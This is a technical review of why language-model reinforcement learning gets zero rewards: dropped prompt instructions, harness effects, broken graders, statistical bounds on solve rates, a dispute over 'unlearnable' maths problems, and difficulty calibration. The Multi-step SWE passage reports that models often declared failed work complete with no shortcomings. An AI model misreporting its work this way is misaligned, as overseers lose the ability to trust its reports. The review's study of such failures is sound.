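*CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that was trained to work at a computer's command line and scored 0 on every attempt. The software had dropped the part of the prompt that explained how to submit an answer. The failure first looked like a length problem, because the length limit cut off 88% of attempts. Raising the limit brought that figure to zero, but the model still never submitted an answer, which looked like a lack of ability. The reward rose above zero once the developers restored the instructions and started the model in the correct folder. The model could not have guessed the submission command, so more training on the faulty prompt would have been wasted.

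Models can also pick up the wrong format during training. *RLAR* (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on several kinds of task, using neural networks to score the answers. Three versions scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The GSM8K instructions asked for the answer after four hash marks, but the models put it in a box, as another mathematics set in the training mix required. A score of zero on problems that models of this size usually solve is a strong sign of a format error.

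The tool interface can also lower a small model's score in subtler ways. A model uses a command line through a *harness*, a program that passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) ran the same models on the same 100 command-line tasks with four harnesses. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scored 43% with a harness designed for small models and 25% with a general-purpose one. GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, got its highest score with a harness that requires sending keystrokes to a live terminal. Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained for command-line work, got its lowest score with that same harness. A developer who tests tasks with the harness that works best for a large model may therefore underestimate a small one.

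Practice can remove many of these failures, but the model may then fail for other reasons. *CoTrace* tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 300 software repairs before and after reinforcement learning, using a harness the model had not trained with. Format failures fell from 55 to 15, but solved repairs rose only from 104 to 110. Most of the additional repairs that reached the grader were wrong.

### Broken tasks and graders

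A task can be impossible because its instructions omit something the grader checks, or because the grader rejects correct work. Such errors are common even in widely used collections such as SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs graded by running tests. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) cites OpenAI's review of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, in which annotators flagged 38.3% for underspecified instructions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions.

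Small faults in a grader can give correct answers a score of zero. Verma describes graders that compare text, so they mark 1/2 wrong when the stored answer is 0.5. In one of his tests, a model used all 512 of its tokens on reasoning before it reached a final answer, and the grader picked an intermediate number out of the unfinished text. The model seemed broken, but it scored 90.5% with a higher token limit, its long reasoning mode turned off and a stricter grader. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), one part of a reward function lacked an input it needed and returned zero throughout a pilot run, with no error message. The trainer now does not start if that input is missing.

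Running a known correct solution through the grader exposes most of these faults, but not requirements missing from the instructions. Having a much stronger model attempt the task from the instructions alone can reveal those. In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 attempt each of their automatically generated tasks 16 times and discarded those it never solved, about half. They acknowledge that this also removes sound tasks that were too hard for o3.

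### How small models fail at the command line

Gandhi and colleagues trained three models of between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on the remaining 3,255 tasks, with a pass/fail reward. On new tasks of the same kind, the smallest model improved from 4% to 18%, and the largest, which had begun with supervised training on a stronger model's solutions, improved from 43% to 59%. After this training, the smallest model reached 2.2% and the largest 6.7% on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 harder tasks written by people.

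In five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the largest model solved 12 at least once. On 30 of the other 77, it got stuck repeating the same commands. On 20, including 11 of those 30, it ran out of turns. It had trained with 16 turns per attempt and had 64 in the test, so a higher limit would probably not have helped the attempts that kept repeating commands. On the remaining 38 tasks, it ended early with a wrong solution, often in specialized fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics. Gandhi and colleagues attribute these failures to missing knowledge. That diagnosis comes from reading the attempts, and a model that misread the task could leave a similar record.

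The model also solved none of the 11 tasks in mathematics (four), machine learning (three) and model training (four). Gandhi and colleagues suggest that their training tasks covered these fields too thinly. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because a model with a 13% chance of solving each task, which was this model's overall rate, would fail all 11 about one time in five.

Suvarna and colleagues compared small and large models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revised version of the same set. The best system on its public leaderboard solves 87.4% of tasks, and the best small model solves 28.8%. In their own runs, Tmax-9B solved 31.5% of tasks per attempt and GLM-5.2, a large model, solved 62.3%. With 32 attempts at each task, Tmax-9B solved 61.8% at least once, about as many as GLM-5.2 solved in a single attempt.

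Much of the gap between the two models therefore consists of tasks that the small one can solve but usually doesn't. These are the tasks that reinforcement learning can use. Tmax-9B never solved the other 38% or so in 32 attempts. On an easier set of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.2 also had 32 attempts, the gap shrank from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0. The difference between models is much larger on some individual tasks, such as one on authenticating a network connection, which Qwen3.5-9B failed in all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32.

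Suvarna and colleagues also had a language model classify the failed attempts. The most common faults in both small and large models were repeating steps, disobeying the instructions and checking the work poorly, but the small models committed them more often. This fits the compounding account, in which a small model can fail every attempt at a long task by making the same kinds of mistakes more often than a large model does.

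### Zero solve rates at every model size

*CoTrace* reports starting scores for four sizes of model on the same 102 command-line tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model solved 10, the 4-billion one about 65, the 9-billion one about 78 and the 27-billion one 97. Harder tasks produce zero solve rates in the strongest models too.

*Multi-step SWE* consists of 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests. Every request allows at least two hours of work and starts from the code that the model wrote for the previous one. A project counts as solved only if every request passes. Zeng, Liu and Lin ran nine leading models four times on each project. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of requests but solved the whole project in only 18.5% of attempts. It solved 31.9% of the projects at least once. For 38 of the 69 projects, no model succeeded in any attempt.

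If steps succeeded independently, a 56.8% pass rate would give a solve rate of about 1% on a project of eight steps. The actual solve rate is far higher because successes cluster, since some projects are easier than others and good early code helps later steps. Across all nine models, a step passed 70.2% of the time after a success and 14.1% of the time after a failure. The formula for compounding errors overestimated solve rates on chains of school problems and underestimates them here, so it is a poor substitute for measuring solve rates on whole tasks.

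The time limit explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of it. In 52% of failed steps, the model reported that the work was complete and mentioned no shortcomings. Models often stopped after passing the public tests or tests they had written themselves, which repeated their own misreading of the requirements. Broken tasks are also unlikely to explain most of the 38 unsolved projects, since every step has a working reference solution and expert engineers reviewed every project twice.

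Nine models each attempted each of the 38 projects four times, and every attempt failed. Training Claude Opus 5.5 on these projects with a pass/fail reward for the whole project would give almost no signal, as would training the 2-billion-parameter model on the command-line tasks it cannot solve.

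## Measuring whether a task is unsolvable or only rarely solved

For any one model, the four failed attempts at each unsolved project in *Multi-step SWE* are weak evidence that the model can't solve it, because a model that solves a project half the time would still fail all four attempts about one time in 16. More failed attempts would be stronger evidence, but with the number usual in training, a developer will mislabel many rarely solved tasks as unsolvable.

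### What a run of failures rules out

The chance that N independent attempts all fail, (1 − p)^N, also gives an upper bound on the solve rate p. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a model fails a task in all N independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its solve rate is p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N for large N. A task with a solve rate above p_max would produce N failures in a row less than 5% of the time.

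| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the solve rate | Chance of a mixed group of eight at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 16 | 17% | 78% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 53% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 31% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2.4% |

When a single training group fails, the developer sees eight failures, which are compatible with a solve rate of 31%. A task with that solve rate would be one of the most useful in the training set. Even after 128 failures, the solve rate may be 2.3%, about the minimum that Barber and Denain's interviewees mention. At that rate, one visit to the task in six would give a group with both successes and failures.

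No finite number of failures can show that a solve rate is exactly zero. A developer can only show that it is below some threshold, and should base that threshold on the lowest solve rate the training run can learn from. A 95% chance of at least one success requires about 300 attempts at a solve rate of 1% and about 3,000 at 0.1%. When each attempt takes thousands of tokens, testing whether the solve rate is above 0.1% is rarely worthwhile, because the model could not learn from a task solved that rarely at a practical group size.

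The bound is a worst case for one task, and most tasks that fail every attempt have solve rates well below it. The 147 problems in Zhu and Han's experiment had each failed 64 times, so their solve rates could have been as high as 4.6%. At that rate, about 31% would have been solved at least once in eight more attempts. Only about 2% were, which corresponds to an average solve rate of roughly 0.25%.

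Some solvable tasks will also look unsolvable, and their number grows with the size of the collection. If a developer makes 32 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks that all have a solve rate of 5%, about 194 will have no successes. A list of "unsolved" tasks is therefore a mixture of impossible tasks, very hard ones, and some less hard ones that went unsolved by chance.

The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so a developer should rule out a faulty grader or a missing instruction before running many attempts.

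### Estimating a whole collection from few attempts

Estimating how many tasks in a collection are rarely solved is easier than determining whether each task is unsolvable or only rarely solved. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) predict the share of problems that a model would solve at least once in k attempts, for k much larger than the number of attempts they could run. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving that problem at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k. They assume that the values of p across the collection follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters that set its shape. They choose the parameters that make the observed counts of successes most probable, then average the formula over the resulting distribution.

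They also change how attempts are allocated, giving each new one to the problem that looks hardest and breaking ties in favor of the problem with the fewest attempts so far. Whether a problem's solve rate is 25% or 75% hardly affects the prediction, because the model will solve it within a few dozen attempts either way. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from problems with solve rates near zero.

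Kazdan and colleagues tested their predictions against 10,000 real attempts at every problem. With a budget of 10,000 attempts for a whole dataset, their method tracked the true curve far better than earlier methods, which extended a straight line on a logarithmic plot. It was at least as good in every setting they tried. However, the method assumes that every solve rate is strictly between 0 and 1. It therefore treats a problem the model can never solve as one it will eventually solve, so it can estimate how rare successes are but not whether some problems are unsolvable.

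### Problems that the model sometimes solves but barely learns

A single success proves that a task is solvable, and under pass/fail reward it also produces a mixed group. Chen, He and Zhao (2026) report in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that learning often doesn't follow. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check.) They trained three models on mathematics problems using GRPO with dynamic sampling and groups of eight, and called a problem hard if the untrained model solved it in fewer than 10% of attempts.

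After training, Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem. They called a hard problem "learnable" if its solve rate had improved, and "unlearnable" if its solve rate was still below 10% even though the model had solved it at least once during training. Problems the model never solved during training formed a separate group. Because the 10% threshold is arbitrary, they repeated the training three times. They kept a problem in the learnable or unlearnable group only if all three runs agreed, and moved it to the never-solved group if the model never solved it in at least one run.

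| Model | Unlearnable | Learnable | No success in at least one run | Remainder (the runs disagreed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% | 21.9% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems, and the last column follows from the other three by subtraction. For two of the three models, about a fifth of the hard problems changed category from one run to the next, which suggests the labels are not fully reliable.

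Chen and colleagues tested whether the unlearnable problems failed to improve because successes were too rare. They sampled 32 attempts per problem and built every group of eight from one success and seven failures, reusing stored successes when there was no fresh one. The learnable problems then improved more slowly, as expected, but the gap between learnable and unlearnable problems remained. Training on the unlearnable problems alone with groups of 64 did not raise the reward meaningfully either. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 7-billion-parameter model improved results on the easy and learnable problems, but the unlearnable ones still lagged.

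Loosening the limits on each update did not help, nor did removing the penalty for moving away from the original model or postponing the unlearnable problems until the model had trained on the rest. In another attempt, GPT-5 wrote five similar problems for each unlearnable one and broke the original into smaller subproblems. The model learned the subproblems well, but its reward on the originals rose only slightly, and its accuracy on other problems stopped improving early, which suggests that it was memorizing.

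Chen and colleagues then compared the directions of the updates that different problems produce. For 100 problems from each group, they sampled 1,000 attempts from the untrained model, kept the correct ones and averaged the parameter changes that would make those attempts more likely. This average is the problem's gradient. They compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Easy problems had similar gradients, so practice on one tends to help with the others. Unlearnable problems had gradients unlike those of any other group and unlike each other's. In one case, problems that differed by only one number had very different gradients.

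They conclude that the model represents these problems badly and that reinforcement learning can't easily repair this. As further evidence, they had GPT-5-mini grade the reasoning in correct answers from 0 to 5, and the reasoning was worst on the unlearnable problems. One answer gave the correct volume of a solid, 32, after describing the solid as a square and multiplying by an irrelevant factor of one-eighth. If many of the rare successes are like this, rewarding them teaches the model nothing it can reuse.

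### The same problems, measured again

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment with the smallest of the three models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 problems from MATH. They ran the training five times, for 120 steps each, and tracked the problems that Chen and colleagues had labelled unlearnable, learnable and easy.

| | Unlearnable | Learnable | Easy |
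|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 156 | 159 | 586 |
| Rise in solve rate per 100 steps, in percentage points | 3.3 | 11.0 | 36.7 |
| Share of visits that gave a mixed group | 32% | 47% | 79% |
| Mixed groups per problem in one run | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 |

The 156 problems labeled unlearnable improved in all five runs, at about a third of the rate of the learnable ones. Chakma and colleagues also tested the model before and after training, with 256 attempts per problem, and found gains of 12 to 13 percentage points on these problems. This is about three times the gain estimated from the training log, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but both measurements show a gain in every run. If the larger figure is right, the group's average ended above the 10% threshold that had defined it.

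Chen and colleagues had reported something similar in a footnote. When they trained for longer, the reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while accuracy on separate test problems fell. This late rise looks like memorization, so eventual improvement doesn't show whether the model has learned a method. Chakma and colleagues' gains came within 120 steps, in a shorter run than the original, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

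The label "no reward" proved less reliable than "unlearnable". Chakma and colleagues identified 292 problems with a solve rate of at most 10% over 128 attempts each. They then applied the original rule to their five training runs, which excluded 218 of these problems because each had no recorded success in at least one run. In a later test with 128 attempts, the model solved 116 of the 218 at least once.

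The rule produces most of this error. In a 120-step run, the model visited each problem about seven times and made about 53 attempts. If a problem's solve rate stayed at 1%, a run would have a 58% chance of recording no success. Requiring a success in each of five runs would therefore exclude the problem about 99% of the time, although the model can solve it. Adding runs makes exclusion more likely, because the model must solve the problem in every run.

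Requiring all runs to agree that a problem is "hard" introduces its own bias. With 32 attempts per run, a problem with a true solve rate of 9%, just under the threshold, counts as hard if the model solves it at most three times. This happens in 68% of runs, but the problem counts as hard in five runs out of five only 14% of the time. As the number of runs grows, only problems with solve rates near zero pass the agreement rule, and the success rule then removes them, so in the limit no problems are left.

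Applying the original rule to five runs left 74 of the 292 problems. Excluding a problem only if all five runs recorded no success left 228. Using a single run left between 145 and 150, so how the runs were combined mattered far more than which run was used.

### How far two labellings agree

Chakma and colleagues measure the agreement between two lists of hard problems using Jaccard similarity, the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists that share no problems. If two lists have 100 problems each and share 77, then 123 problems appear on at least one list and the similarity is 77/123, about 0.63.

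The calculated agreement between two labellings of the same model, with eight attempts per problem, is expected to be 0.63. With eight attempts and a 10% cutoff, a problem is labelled "hard" only if every attempt fails. If the developer ran the test again, almost a quarter of the problems on each list of hard problems would be missing from the other.

| Attempts per problem | Agreement (Jaccard) | Problems shared by two lists of 100 |
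|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | 77 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 84 |
| about 40 | 0.80 | 89 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 93 |
| about 242 (projected) | 0.90 | 95 |

The expected agreement depends on q, the probability that a problem with a given solve rate is labeled "hard" in one test. The problem appears on both lists with probability q² and on at least one with probability 2q − q². The expected agreement is the average of q² over all the problems divided by the average of 2q − q². A problem with a solve rate of 0.1% is almost always on both lists, and one with a solve rate of 50% is almost always on neither, so nearly all the disagreement comes from problems close to the cutoff. The problem at 9% in the example above appears on both lists 46% of the time and on exactly one 44% of the time.

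The average requires the true distribution of solve rates, which Chakma and colleagues estimated from 128 attempts per problem, allowing for the noise in those attempts. They predicted agreements of 0.81 for 40 attempts and 0.84 for 64 before sampling any of the 212,784 responses used to check them. The measured agreements were 0.85 and 0.87. This is a good test of the method. The numbers of attempts would differ for another model, dataset or threshold, because they depend on how many problems have solve rates near the threshold.

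Adding a few attempts can lower the agreement. With ten attempts, a problem can have one success and stay within the 10% cut-off. With 19 attempts, it is still allowed only one, so the cut-off is in effect stricter, at about 5%. The predicted agreement is 0.74 with ten attempts and 0.72 with 19.

Two tests of the same unchanged model, with 32 attempts per problem, agreed at 0.80, and tests of two separately trained models agreed at 0.75. Sampling noise therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the apparent disagreement between training runs.

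Repeating a shallow test and keeping only the problems labelled "hard" every time wastes information. Chakma and colleagues compared two uses of 128 attempts at the same problems. Pooling them into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting them into four blocks of 32 and requiring the label "hard" in every block gave 0.79. Suppose the four blocks contain 4, 2, 1 and 0 successes. The total is 7 in 128, or 5.5%, which is under the threshold, but the split test drops the problem because one block had four successes. Each block reduces a count to a yes or no, so a block that narrowly misses the "hard" label counts the same as one that misses it by a wide margin. Several training runs are still useful for finding out whether a problem becomes learnable in some runs and not others.

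The replication's response limit of 1,024 tokens, against 5,120 in the original study, was a possible weakness. Raising it cut the share of unfinished responses from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the new list's agreement with the old one was 0.90, as high as between two tests under identical conditions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same study, the grader could find no answer in 79% of responses under the limit, and two-thirds of the problems counted as hard. Chakma and colleagues set that result aside because it mostly reflected the response limit.

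### How much of the gradient gap remains

The evidence from gradients has a related weakness. Chakma and colleagues calculated each problem's gradient by averaging over its correct attempts, and hard problems have fewer of them. Out of 200 attempts per problem, the median number correct was 8 for the unlearnable problems and 65 for the easy ones. Each attempt's gradient contains some of what is common to the problem and a lot of noise, which averaging reduces. Two gradients averaged from a few attempts each will therefore look dissimilar even if the underlying directions are the same.

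Chakma and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of correct attempts for every problem. The similarity among easy problems was 2.33 times that among unlearnable ones without matching, and 1.54 times (95% interval 1.26 to 1.88) with 11 correct attempts per problem. Most of the change came from the easy problems, whose similarity fell from 0.33 to 0.14 when their gradients were computed from 11 attempts instead of about 64. Matching removed about half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

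The remaining half is hard to interpret because only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had 11 correct attempts, and these were the easier ones. Eleven of the 28 had solve rates above 10%. Chakma and colleagues do not present 1.54 as the corrected figure for the whole group. When the comparison included only problems still below 10%, the figure was 1.43, so some difference between the groups is probably real.

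They also checked whether the slow learning came from having fewer mixed groups, or from GRPO shrinking the updates on hard problems when it divides by the spread of the scores. The number of mixed groups explains only part of the difference. On average, the unlearnable problems gave about two-thirds as many mixed groups as the learnable ones but learned at a third of the speed, and 35 of the 156 gave at least as many as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. GRPO's division made the updates about 17% larger on hard problems than on easy ones, so it doesn't explain the slow learning.

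Chakma and colleagues could not examine the quality of the successes because they had not stored the responses from training. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a relevant test, which kept the first 90% of the reasoning in attempts by two 30-billion-parameter models and sampled new endings. For short correct attempts at hard problems, only about 74% of the new endings were correct. Nearly all of them should have been correct if the reasoning had already determined the answer, so some of the original answers were probably guesses. A 0.5-billion-parameter model may well guess more often, but nobody has run this test on the disputed problems.

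The replication covers one small model and a short run, and doesn't test Chen and colleagues' two larger models. "Unlearnable" is too strong for the small model, since it improved on the problems. The replication does support the weaker claim that the model learned slowly from some problems even though they regularly gave it mixed groups. Neither study has established why. A developer who finds a success on a formerly zero-reward task should not assume that the task will now train well.

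### Removing the labelled problems from training

Unreliable labels might still be good enough for choosing training data. Chakma and colleagues tested this with two reduced versions of the training set. One left out the problems that counted as hard in all five runs, about a fifth of the set, and the other left out those that counted as hard in any of the five, about two-fifths. To estimate how much training signal each version lost, they added up each removed problem's chance of producing a mixed group. For comparison, they also removed the same numbers of problems at random. They trained on each version five times, for 120 steps each time.

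| Training set | Signal removed | Accuracy on 500 new problems | Accuracy on 2,000 other new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,023 problems | 0% | 31.4% | 45.1% |
| Without those hard in all five runs | 5.0% | 31.2% | 45.0% |
| Same number removed at random | 21.8% | 31.2% | 44.7% |
| Without those hard in any run | 27.6% | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Same number removed at random | 39.9% | 30.8% | 44.5% |

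One of the two ways of removing hard problems lost more than five times as much signal as the other, and the resulting models' scores differed by 0.25 percentage points on the smaller test and 0.01 on the larger.

This does not show that the two training sets are equally good. The 95% interval for the difference on the smaller test runs from −1.02 to +0.52 points, so the version that lost more signal could be a point worse. Chakma and colleagues calculated in advance that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.9 points. The larger test is more informative, with an interval of 0.3 points either way, but it too used only one model trained for a short time.

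Dynamic sampling would also have hidden part of any effect, because every version of the model learned from 32 mixed groups per update. Removing hard problems changed which problems supplied those groups and how many attempts sampling wasted, but test accuracy does not measure the waste. The only drop in accuracy clearly larger than chance would explain on both tests was about 0.6 points, and it came from removing two-fifths of the problems at random.

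### Cheaper estimates of the solve rate

Attempting every task 40 times, and repeating this as the model changes, would take more compute than is available for many training runs. Several methods instead estimate solve rates from the model's earlier attempts, or from the text of the task alone. For generated tasks, a developer can also fit a curve to the solve rates at a few difficulty settings.

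Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning*, keep a running estimate for each task in the form of a beta distribution with two counts, α for successes and β for failures, both starting at 1. After a group of k attempts with s successes, the counts become

α ← λα + (1 − λ) + s
β ← λβ + (1 − λ) + k − s

The estimated solve rate is α/(α + β). The factor λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of old results because the model has changed since they were recorded. For the next step, the procedure draws a random value from each task's distribution and selects the tasks with values closest to 50%. The random draw gives tasks with uncertain solve rates some chance of selection.

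In their experiments, the estimates had a rank correlation above 0.5 with measured solve rates, so the two put tasks in broadly the same order. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, choosing tasks this way gave about the same average accuracy as dynamic sampling (51.8% against 52.0%) with a quarter of the attempts. Their theorem about the estimation error is less useful than this evidence because its bound, applied repeatedly, settles at 50 percentage points or more for any λ. Always guessing a solve rate of 50% would never be off by more than 50 points.

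*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with several others while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO. Each method had to pick out problems with a solve rate of 50%. The researchers estimated the real solve rates of 200 problems from eight new attempts at each, so these estimates were noisy. The table gives the average distance between the estimated rates and the 50% target, in percentage points.

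| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No estimate (random choice) | 37 |
| Asking the model how likely it is to succeed | 37 |
| Uncertainty of the model's first 64 tokens | 31 |
| Failure rate in stored attempts | 30 |
| Bayesian estimate (Qu and colleagues) | 28 |
| Prediction from embeddings | 28 |
| Reweighted stored attempts (DARE) | 19 |
| Eight fresh attempts at every problem | 17 |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and similar texts have similar numbers. The embedding method makes eight attempts at each of 256 reference problems, then predicts the solve rate of any other problem from the solve rates of similar reference problems. *DARE* reuses stored attempts and weights each one by how likely the current model is to write it, relative to the older model that wrote it. When too few stored attempts have significant weight, *DARE* uses the embedding method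 instead.

Zhou and colleagues chose the cut-off for this fallback on the same 200 problems they used for the comparison, which makes their method look somewhat better than it is. With the worst cut-off they tried, its error was 25 points, still lower than the errors of the other low-compute methods. Those methods' errors began to grow after about 40 training steps, as the model being trained became less like the one that had produced their data.

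Better estimates did not clearly produce better models. When every method used the same rule for choosing problems, accuracy on 500 test problems ranged from 67.4% for random choice to 69.8%. *DARE*'s estimator and asking the model tied for the top score, even though asking the model had estimated solve rates no better than chance. On a test of that size, random variation alone would produce a difference of about two points. Zhou and colleagues conclude that choosing problems by difficulty mainly speeds up training and adds little to final accuracy.

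None of these methods helps much in telling a rarely solved task from an unsolvable one, since they aim to find tasks with solve rates near 50%. If all the stored attempts at a task have failed, reweighting them still gives a solve rate of exactly zero. The Bayesian estimate, by contrast, can stay too high. With groups of eight and λ = 0.5, the value Zhou and colleagues used, the estimate for a task that the model always fails levels off at 1/18, or 5.6%, however many attempts it makes. Embeddings can give a plausible figure for a task with no history, but that figure is based on tasks that look similar, and a small change in wording or length can make a task much harder.

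For tasks with success rates near zero, fresh attempts are still the most dependable evidence, and a developer can limit how many are made. Chakma and colleagues tested a procedure that makes between eight and 64 attempts at a problem, stopping once the results are clear enough to classify it as above or below a threshold. It averaged 20 attempts per problem and misclassified 4.9% of problems, compared with 6.7% for a fixed 32 attempts. Using the procedure to decide which problems to replay during training changed the final model's accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

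## Setting task difficulty for frontier models and for smaller ones

Developers set much of a training run's difficulty before it starts, when they choose which tasks to buy, write or generate. *Difficulty calibration* means choosing tasks so that a given model's solve rate falls in a target range. The ranges AI labs use suit their own models, which are among the strongest available. A developer who copies those ranges for a small model will get mostly zero rewards.

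### What labs look for in a training task

Several of Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees wanted a minimum solve rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One success in 64 is a solve rate of 1.6%. At that rate, 12% of groups of eight attempts and 64% of groups of 64 contain both successes and failures.

A single batch of 64 attempts is a rough test of this minimum. A task with a 2% solve rate produces no success 27% of the time, and a task with a 0.5% solve rate produces at least one success 27% of the time. A developer who rejects tasks with no success in 128 attempts would wrongly reject about 8% of tasks with a 2% solve rate but let through 47% of those with a 0.5% solve rate.

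The interviewee who would include some tasks at 0% suggested mixing them with tasks at 5% and 30%. Another interviewee wanted the tasks to share skills.

A lab might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A likely reason is that the model has less left to gain from the task and would learn more from the same attempts on harder ones. The chance that a group of attempts will include both successes and failures does not explain the threshold, because for groups of eight it is 94% at a solve rate of 70%, the same as at 30%.

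If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible. One founder of an environment company would accept such a task only after a *blind solve*, in which a second person completes it independently. A blind solve can also reveal a requirement missing from the instructions.

Many of the tasks with the lowest solve rates are impossible. To build Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a set of 82 hard tasks for testing AI agents, the developers started with 6,627 tasks from 54 existing collections. They kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. An AI reviewer passed only 307 of these, and human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In one collection, a simulator never triggered the events a task depended on, so every attempt ran out of time.

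Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, with rare software tasks reaching $20,000. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of computation during training. A lab therefore typically spends more on its model's attempts than on the task, and wastes both sums if the model never succeeds. A small model's attempts cost much less, so the price of the task matters more, which makes public task collections and task generators attractive.

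### Why the same tasks give a small model zeros

If a small model makes mistakes twice as often per step as a large one on a task with many steps, its solve rate is roughly the square of the large model's, because (1 − 2e)^n is close to ((1 − e)^n)² when the error rate e is small. If it makes mistakes three times as often, its solve rate is roughly the cube. The table applies this to solve rates that labs mention.

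| Large model's solve rate | Small model, twice the errors | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Small model, three times the errors | Chance of a mixed group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 49% | 99% | 34% | 97% |
| 30% | 9% | 53% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 0.0008% | under 0.01% |

A large model can learn from tasks it solves 5% of the time, but those tasks are close to useless for training a small model. The best tasks for the small model are those the large model solves 70% of the time, which a lab training the large model would drop as too easy. Actual solve rates differ from calculated ones because successes cluster and some steps need facts that the small model lacks, but the gap between the two models usually widens as tasks get harder.

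A developer can also change the model instead of the tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward. They measured its average solve rate over three tests of software repair and command-line work. Reinforcement learning alone raised the average from 2.7% to 3.6%. The score on one of the command-line tests rose from 1.3% to 7.8%, but the score on software repair fell from 5.3% to 1.0%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on a stronger model's solutions, its average was 15.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 21.7%.

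That gain depended on the tasks. Raoof and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model separately on each of eight task sources, with the same settings. The table gives the average training reward for four of them. Each attempt scored 1 or 0, so this average is close to the average solve rate.

| Source of tasks | Reward early in training | Later reward | Average on the three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
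| Short Python functions | 0.47 | 0.51 at its peak | 21.7% |
| Freelance-style jobs | 0.54 | 0.73 | 15.3% |
| Mixed coding problems | 0.06 | 0.36 | 16.2% |
| Programming contests | 0.06 | 0.14 | 15.1% |

The short functions and the freelance jobs started at similar solve rates, near the level that gives the largest number of mixed groups, but only training on the functions clearly improved the model on the three tests. Repeated runs differed by about two points, so the other three sources show little or no gain over the 15.1% starting point. A suitable solve rate lets the model learn the training tasks, but the skills it learns may not help elsewhere. Even in the best run, reward later collapsed to about 0.13 as most attempts ran out of time, and the 21.7% result comes from a copy of the model saved before the collapse.

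Time limits can also favor the model that a developer used to set them. Most limits in Harbor-Index are 1.2 to 1.5 times the running time of the fastest leading model. In their tests, Raoof and colleagues instead adjusted limits to each model's speed. They doubled the limit for their 8-billion-parameter models, which wrote about 150 tokens per second, and multiplied it by 16 for their 32-billion-parameter models, which wrote about 30, with a cap of two hours. With a fixed limit, the larger models could have failed tasks because they were slower.

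### Difficulty tiers in DELTA

Some developers sort tasks into tiers and suggest a tier for each size of model. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this in DELTA, a collection of programming problem generators. One part, Manufactoria, adapts a puzzle game in which the player designs a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. The model writes the factory as a program in an invented language. The program can remove a color from the front of the tape or add one to the end, and it uses the colors to decide where to send each robot.

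Sun and colleagues grouped 14 families of problems into tiers by the average score of four well-known models.

| Tier | Families | Example | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | Accept the tape if it is exactly red, blue, blue | Models of 1.5 billion or 4 billion parameters |
| Easy | 4 | Accept the tape if it contains red, yellow, yellow in a row | The same small models |
| Medium | 3 | Put blue, red at the beginning of the tape | GPT-5 and similar models |
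| Hard | 4 | Read the colors as a binary number and add 8 | GPT-5 and similar models |

Of the four models, only GPT-5 solved a meaningful share of the medium problems, and none solved the hard ones. These results are from 2025, so "hard" means hard for that year's models.

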